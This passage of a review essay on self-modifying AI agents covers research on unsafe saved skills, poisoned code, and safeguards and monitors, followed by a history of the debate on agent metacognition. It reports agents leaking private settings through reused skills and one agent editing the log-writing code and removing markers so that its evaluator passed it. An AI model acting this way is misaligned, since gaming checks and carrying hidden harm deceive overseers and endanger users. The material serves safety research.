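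In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how faults carry over between tasks through an agent's skills, which are procedures it saves for reuse. For example, a user might ask an agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. A later user who asks only for the standard setup would get the same leak.

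Their test had 25 episodes. In each, an agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks in alternating groups, then three more harmless tasks in a new session. Every task started in a fresh environment, and only the saved skills carried over. Mao and colleagues tried 21 combinations of agent and learning method:

- all 21 saved unsafe skills;
- 19 retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session;
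- 15 caused harm there.

Agents without saved skills caused almost no harm in the new session. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in that session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the earlier malicious requests. In two combinations that they studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised average harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. All the agents ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, so agents running on other models might save or reuse unsafe skills at different rates.

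Agents can also acquire faults from outside sources. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but this rose to 69.0% when it was told to check the project's safety first. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contamination from a corrupted benchmark can pass to later versions of a self-modifying coding agent and often persists after further evolution on clean benchmarks.

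### What the safeguards leave uncovered

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluation of hyperagents fixed partly for safety, and accept that this limits how far the system can modify itself. DGM's tool-use experiment showed that a fixed evaluator isn't enough if agents can alter the evidence it receives. The agents couldn't see the checking program, but they could edit the code that wrote the log it read.

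In Mao and colleagues' study, learning made agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased the harm they did on malicious tasks in 17. A developer who measured only usefulness would have missed the increase in harm. One remedy is to repeat safety tests after an agent has learned, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes such tests for agents that store memories and tools.

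**Held-out tests.** Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that keeping test tasks away from agents prevents the answers from leaking but does not stop an agent from gaming the measure it is trying to improve. The agent that removed the markers would probably have passed the same check on any new task, because the check would have found no markers.

Both DGM and the hyperagents ran in containers, closed-off environments with limits on running time and network access. A container limits the damage that an agent can do during an experiment, but any fault in the agent's code or memory remains when somebody uses the agent elsewhere. Mao and colleagues' results show that separating tasks achieves little by itself. Their agents got a new container for every task, but most combinations still carried harm into the new session through the one thing they kept.

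**Version history and rollback.** DGM's archive lets a researcher trace a fault and return to an earlier version, but only if the researcher notices the fault and can work out when it entered. The customer-service agent changed abruptly, and its logs pointed to a single refund. The self-trained models declined gradually, which left no obvious version to restore. Das and colleagues could attribute failures to self-modification as a whole but not to a particular saved change, because they did not compare agents that differed only in that change. Rollback also cannot recall private data that an agent has already sent out.

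People, not the evaluator, identified the agent that had removed the markers. They could do this in a run of 150 iterations, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them. Unsafe changes may also look innocent. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would seem to a reviewer, and the average rating was about 4 out of 5 in most combinations tested.

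Part of the review can be automated. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning before it acts. In tests on one model, Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools. When the fault is in a tool's code, the model's reasoning for using the tool can look sensible. The monitor also needs access to the model's full reasoning, which some companies don't provide.

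Mao and colleagues tested a safeguard, SafeEvolve, that combines automatic review with a form of rollback. When an agent writes a skill, a critic marks the unsafe passages and another component deletes or narrows them. If tasks that use the skill later end in harm, the system retires it. A second version also checks that an edited skill still works on harmless tasks. The researchers compared both with an existing security add-on, SecureClaw, and with a version of SafeEvolve that considered only usefulness. The table gives the results for the new session:

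| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve, usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve with checks on usefulness | 5.3% | 52.0% |

All four safeguards greatly reduced the harm that carried over. SafeEvolve had the lowest rate, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task in 150, and SecureClaw's agents completed far more of their work. Agents retrieved an unsafe skill in 8.7% of new-session tasks under SafeEvolve, compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw. The safeguards did little to block the original malicious requests, and agents still carried out about two-thirds of them. The test covered one agent, OpenClaw, with two learning methods.

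Other safeguards are supported by less evidence. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool for security flaws before the agent saves it and having a language model check it again before reuse, but they had not tested either step.

### AI-led research at the laboratories

All these failures occurred in controlled experiments, and in most of them the language model itself did not change. AI companies also use their models to help develop new models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so the estimate is not independent.

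As Koch argued, whether such work counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Claude contributes to later models under human supervision, whereas DGM tested and kept its agents' edits without human approval. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback loops in which AI speeds up its own development were not yet self-sustaining.

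## Whether capable agents need metacognition (1958–2026)

An agent that cannot modify itself cannot save a harmful change to itself, so designers have a good reason to leave out self-modification unless agents need it. Researchers have disagreed since before HACKER about whether they do. They also disagree about whether agents need the milder parts of metacognition, such as detecting or explaining mistakes.

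### An improvable improver and a second brain

Fifteen years before HACKER, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that a program's way of improving should itself be open to improvement. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed the "advice taker", a program that a person could improve by telling it facts, even without knowing how it worked. McCarthy planned to design it with Marvin Minsky. He later called the paper probably the first on logical AI, in which a program stores its knowledge as statements of logic.

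McCarthy listed five features that a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence. It should be able to represent any behaviour, and interesting changes in behaviour should be simple to express. All but the most routine behaviour should be improvable, including "the improving mechanism". The system also needed a way to build reusable subroutines and a concept of partial success, because clear successes and failures are too rare on hard problems.

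His example of existing machine learning was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It adjusted the weight it gave each factor in a position, and it stored earlier games so it could play differently when it reached a position it had lost from before. Samuel had anticipated both kinds of change, but the program could not discover an abstract principle such as "the opposition", which players use to work out who will have to give way in an endgame.

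A machine could in principle learn anything by trying out arbitrary programs, but McCarthy pointed out that hardly any of those programs do anything interesting, and that a small change in what a program does may require a large change in its code. He compared this to mutating a blueprint, which often produces parts that do not meet. Lenat had the same problem when EURISKO edited large blocks of Lisp.

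McCarthy listed what should be open to change but did not specify who should change it. In early versions of the advice taker, a person would have made each improvement by stating it to the program. His list therefore supports a design that can be revised more clearly than an agent that revises itself.

Minsky later proposed that one part of a mind could watch another. *B-Brains*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, describes an A-brain that senses and acts on the world and a B-brain that senses and acts only on the A-brain. B can make A try something else when A keeps repeating itself, or take a broader view when A gets lost in detail. B can also influence how A learns.

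B does not need to know A's goals, much as a management consultant can assess a client's strategy without mastering the client's profession. Minitap's loop detector likewise looks for repeated actions and unchanged screens, whatever the task. Minsky noted that adding up a long column of numbers looks like a loop, so B might interrupt A while A was making good progress. He also warned that if A and B watched each other too closely, the whole system could become unstable.

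### Two arguments for a requirement

In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents need three abilities to keep improving. Metacognitive knowledge is an assessment of one's own skills, the task, and the available ways of learning. Planning decides what to learn and how, and evaluation judges whether the learning worked and adjusts later plans. An athlete learning a new sport uses all three when she recognises she lacks agility, chooses drills to improve it, and finds a coach once practising alone stops helping.

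Most current agents leave this work to a fixed procedure that people designed, which Liu and van der Schaar call extrinsic metacognition. It is intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions while it learns. Their case for intrinsic metacognition has four premises:

1. Sustained improvement requires choices about what to learn and how, and checks on progress.
2. A fixed procedure for making these choices suits only some tasks and some levels of ability.
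3. An agent that keeps improving will outgrow the procedure.
4. People cannot keep redesigning the procedure without holding the agent back.

One of their examples for the second premise is STaR, a 2022 method in which a language model writes out its reasoning on many problems and trains on the attempts that reached the correct answer. This works when the answers are known, but it does not carry over easily to a skill such as delicate hand movement. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that self-improvement loops lose their effect when a model gets better at solving problems than at judging its own solutions. That finding is a problem for their conclusion, because if the model's judgement is the weak point, giving it more of the judging will not help until its judgement improves.

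Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is better evidence for Liu and van der Schaar's position. It keeps track of its skills and proposes its own next task, and it outperformed a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. But Voyager always learns in the same way, so the result supports letting an agent choose what to learn and provides little evidence on whether to let it choose how. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that few systems, if any, revise how they learn, and they call their evidence preliminary.

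The fourth premise concerns how much human labour is needed. Researchers who adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand roughly matched what hyperagents did for themselves, but they had to repeat the work for each kind of task. Liu and van der Schaar suggest that people and agents share the work, for example by having people set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them. An agent left alone, they argue, could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values.

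Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, start from problems whose best answer cannot be calculated, because the values at stake may not be comparable, the situation may be unlike anything the agent has experienced, or the calculation may be too large. People manage such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what causes what. These strategies need the right information, they can conflict, and they can stop working when circumstances change. In one of the paper's examples, a leading cardiologist who does not understand a patient's symptoms has to decide whether to trust her own judgement or defer to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history.

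Johnson and colleagues conclude that an agent needs processes that seek information, choose between strategies and check that the outcome makes sense. They define metacognitive AI more strictly, as AI that models its own computations and uses that model to improve later ones. Their argument supports the need for the three processes better than the need for a self-model. A hospital rule requiring a second opinion whenever a patient's symptoms match no known diagnosis would work without any model of how the doctor thinks. To show that an agent needs a self-model, they would also have to argue that no fixed rule or learned habit copes with enough unfamiliar situations. Their evidence that language models invented answers and misjudged their own abilities comes mostly from studies published in 2024. It shows that those models monitored themselves badly, but not that a self-model would have solved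 the problem.

### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that most intelligent behaviour involves the kind of reasoning that metacognition is supposed to supervise. In *Intelligence without Reason* (1991), he objected that AI researchers had started from thought and reason, which people know only through introspection.

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) describes the alternative before criticising it. The designer builds simple activities such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, gives each one only the sensing it needs, and adds more complex activities on top. A built-in priority order determines which activity takes control. For example, a robot that collects drink cans might move its hand whenever its view stops shifting and it senses a streak of red.

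If the hand missed the can, the red would still be in view and could trigger another attempt. The robot would recover without recording the failure, and because it has no plan, a meta level would have no planning to inspect. Its built-in priorities also resolve conflicts between activities, a job that Johnson and colleagues assign to metacognition.

According to Kirsh, Brooks thought about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh accepts that a creature can do a surprising amount without them, but argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much simpler with them. A concept captures what several situations have in common, so a creature can apply it to a new one. For example, a robot that had dropped a wet can and a wet bottle could use the concept "wet" to expect trouble with a wet cup, whereas without the concept it might have to drop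 the cup to learn that it was slippery.

In *Levels of Mental Activities*, Minsky raises a related objection to models that only link situations to actions, which is that most rules have exceptions. A wristwatch usually gives the right time, but not if it has stopped. A designer can write the exceptions into the rule, but those exceptions have exceptions too.

Brooks replied that critics had exaggerated his position. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the debate named after one of his papers, quotes him as allowing partial models of the world but rejecting explicit representations of goals. Without explicit goals, a robot could not diagnose failures the way HACKER did. HACKER could detect that clearing block B would undo "A on B" only because it kept a record of the goals it had achieved. In Brooks's approach, a person who saw the robot fail would have to find the cause and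 add or adjust an activity.

### Learning and selection in place of a self-model

Other researchers accept that complex behaviour needs representations but doubt that a designer should write them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power, especially search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. On this view, a large model trained on enough experience will outperform a hand-written library of failure types like Meta-AQUA's.

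Sutton's argument counts only against writing the self-model by hand, because a learning system may acquire its own. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, cites a robot built by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson in 2006 that continuously inferred a model of its own body and used it to recover after damage. Its designers did not have to describe each possible injury in advance.

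Another alternative is to have something outside the agent do the checking. Kambhampati's group found that language models planned better when a sound program checked their plans than when they criticised their plans themselves. Rong He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that selection can raise an agent's score even if the agent's edits do not target the failures that prompted them.

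Selection works only if useful changes are fairly common among the candidates, as McCarthy's objection to trying out arbitrary programs shows. The Darwin Gödel Machine met this condition because a language model wrote its edits. Selection can therefore replace the diagnosis of a particular failure, but it still needs a source of edits that draws on extensive knowledge of programs.

### What each requirement depends on

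Much of the disagreement comes from treating metacognition as a single ability. An agent could detect a failure without knowing its cause, or know the cause without being able to change the method responsible. Each requirement needs its own argument:

| Claim about the agent | What its supporters need to show | What its opponents need to show |
|---|---|---|
| It must detect its own failures | It often acts where nothing else will reveal a failure in time | People, outside checks or simple sensing will reveal the failures that matter |
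| It must represent their causes | Trial and error is too slow or too dangerous | Changes are cheap to test, and enough of them work |
| It must be able to change its own methods | It will outgrow any fixed method, and people cannot replace the method fast enough | One method is general enough, or people can revise it when necessary |

The claim that capable agents need to detect failures has the broadest support. Even the can-collecting robot has to respond differently to a can it has picked up and one it has missed, and selection requires an evaluator. The dispute is about whether detection has to happen inside the agent. A coding agent can leave much of the detection to thorough tests, whereas an agent that gives medical advice may receive no signal until a patient has acted on it. Minsky's stopped watch is hard to catch by simple sensing because the reading looks normal. An agent would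 have to know something about how watches fail, or compare the watch with another clock, to suspect a fault.

How much an agent needs to know about the causes of its failures depends on how much time or damage a wrong guess causes. Suppose an agent could make 1,000 different changes and exactly one would fix its fault. If it tries them in random order, it will need about 500 attempts on average. A diagnosis that narrows the candidates to ten reduces this to 5.5. Even if the diagnosis is right only 60% of the time, and the agent must try the other 990 changes when it is wrong, the average is about 206. In a simulator that runs a test every second, an agent without a diagnosis finishes in under nine minutes on average and hardly needs one, but a robot that risks a fall on every attempt does.

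Samuel's checkers program shows that some repairs need no explanation, since it could avoid repeating a lost game without identifying why it had lost. The chess program that missed the bishop's attack learned more from its loss because it traced the loss to its focus rules, so the repair also covered other pieces and positions. Representing causes therefore matters most when the agent has to generalise from a few failures. The agent also needs to be able to act on the information it has. Koch gives the example of a person who learns about a property of their own brain from an external measurement but cannot change it.

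The claim that agents must be able to change their own methods has the weakest support. A fixed method can be very flexible, as Koch's account of meta-reinforcement learning illustrates. In work by Wang and colleagues from 2016, an outside algorithm trained a neural network until the network's own activity implemented another learning procedure, which let it adapt to a new task. Koch would not count this adaptation as a change of method as long as the learned procedure stayed the same. Liu and van der Schaar's second premise therefore depends on how flexible such a procedure can be, which they do not measure.

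The hyperagents provide the most direct evidence for metacognition, but their earlier experience saved time without clearly raising their final score. This supports the claim that metacognition speeds up improvement, but does not show that agents need it to improve. It also does not show that an agent needs metacognition if it is already good at its job and has no need to keep improving.

### Metacognition acquired in training

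Reasoning models criticise and revise their plans without a separate component for doing so. Liu and colleagues report that some studies find behaviour that resembles metacognition, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own answers well. Steyvers and Peters hold that human and machine metacognition still differ in important ways, including how far feedback and training can improve them and whether they transfer between tasks.

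Liu and van der Schaar would not disqualify an ability because it came from training. They point out that people set up every agent in some way, and they look instead at whether the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning. Koch's condition is stricter in one respect, since the agent's representation of its own method has to help cause the change. Neither requires a separate module. Kirsh had likewise allowed in 1991 that a system could have concepts without containing symbols an observer could pick out. If a trained network meets Koch's condition, its metacognition is as real as the chess program's, though much harder to verify.

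Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training reliably produces this ability. Training usually rewards a model's output, so a model can be rewarded for bad reasoning if the judge happens to like its answer. They suggest training models first to recognise when a strategy such as admitting ignorance is appropriate, and then to carry it out. They also list designs with separate parts, including a controller that chooses between strategies and an "auditor" that looks for contradictions. The paper does not compare these proposals with a model that learns to monitor itself.

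Even if training makes a separate module unnecessary for monitoring, one reason to keep some of the work separate is to keep the agent's records intact. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky wrote that human self-awareness captures only a little of the recent past, and that each attempt to examine a temporary memory distorts it. By contrast, a log that ordinary code writes and protects does not change when the agent reads it.

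The other reason is independence. A model that makes a mistake may repeat it when checking its work, and an agent that can edit its evaluator can get any change approved. Yang's design gives the agent a detailed self-model but bases the record of its abilities on test results instead of the model's self-reports. The agent can propose changes to itself, but a separate system, whose rules the agent cannot change, accepts them only if they improve performance on held-out tasks and pass safety tests. Yang has not built the design, so it shows only that an agent's self-knowledge and outside control of its changes are compatible in principle.
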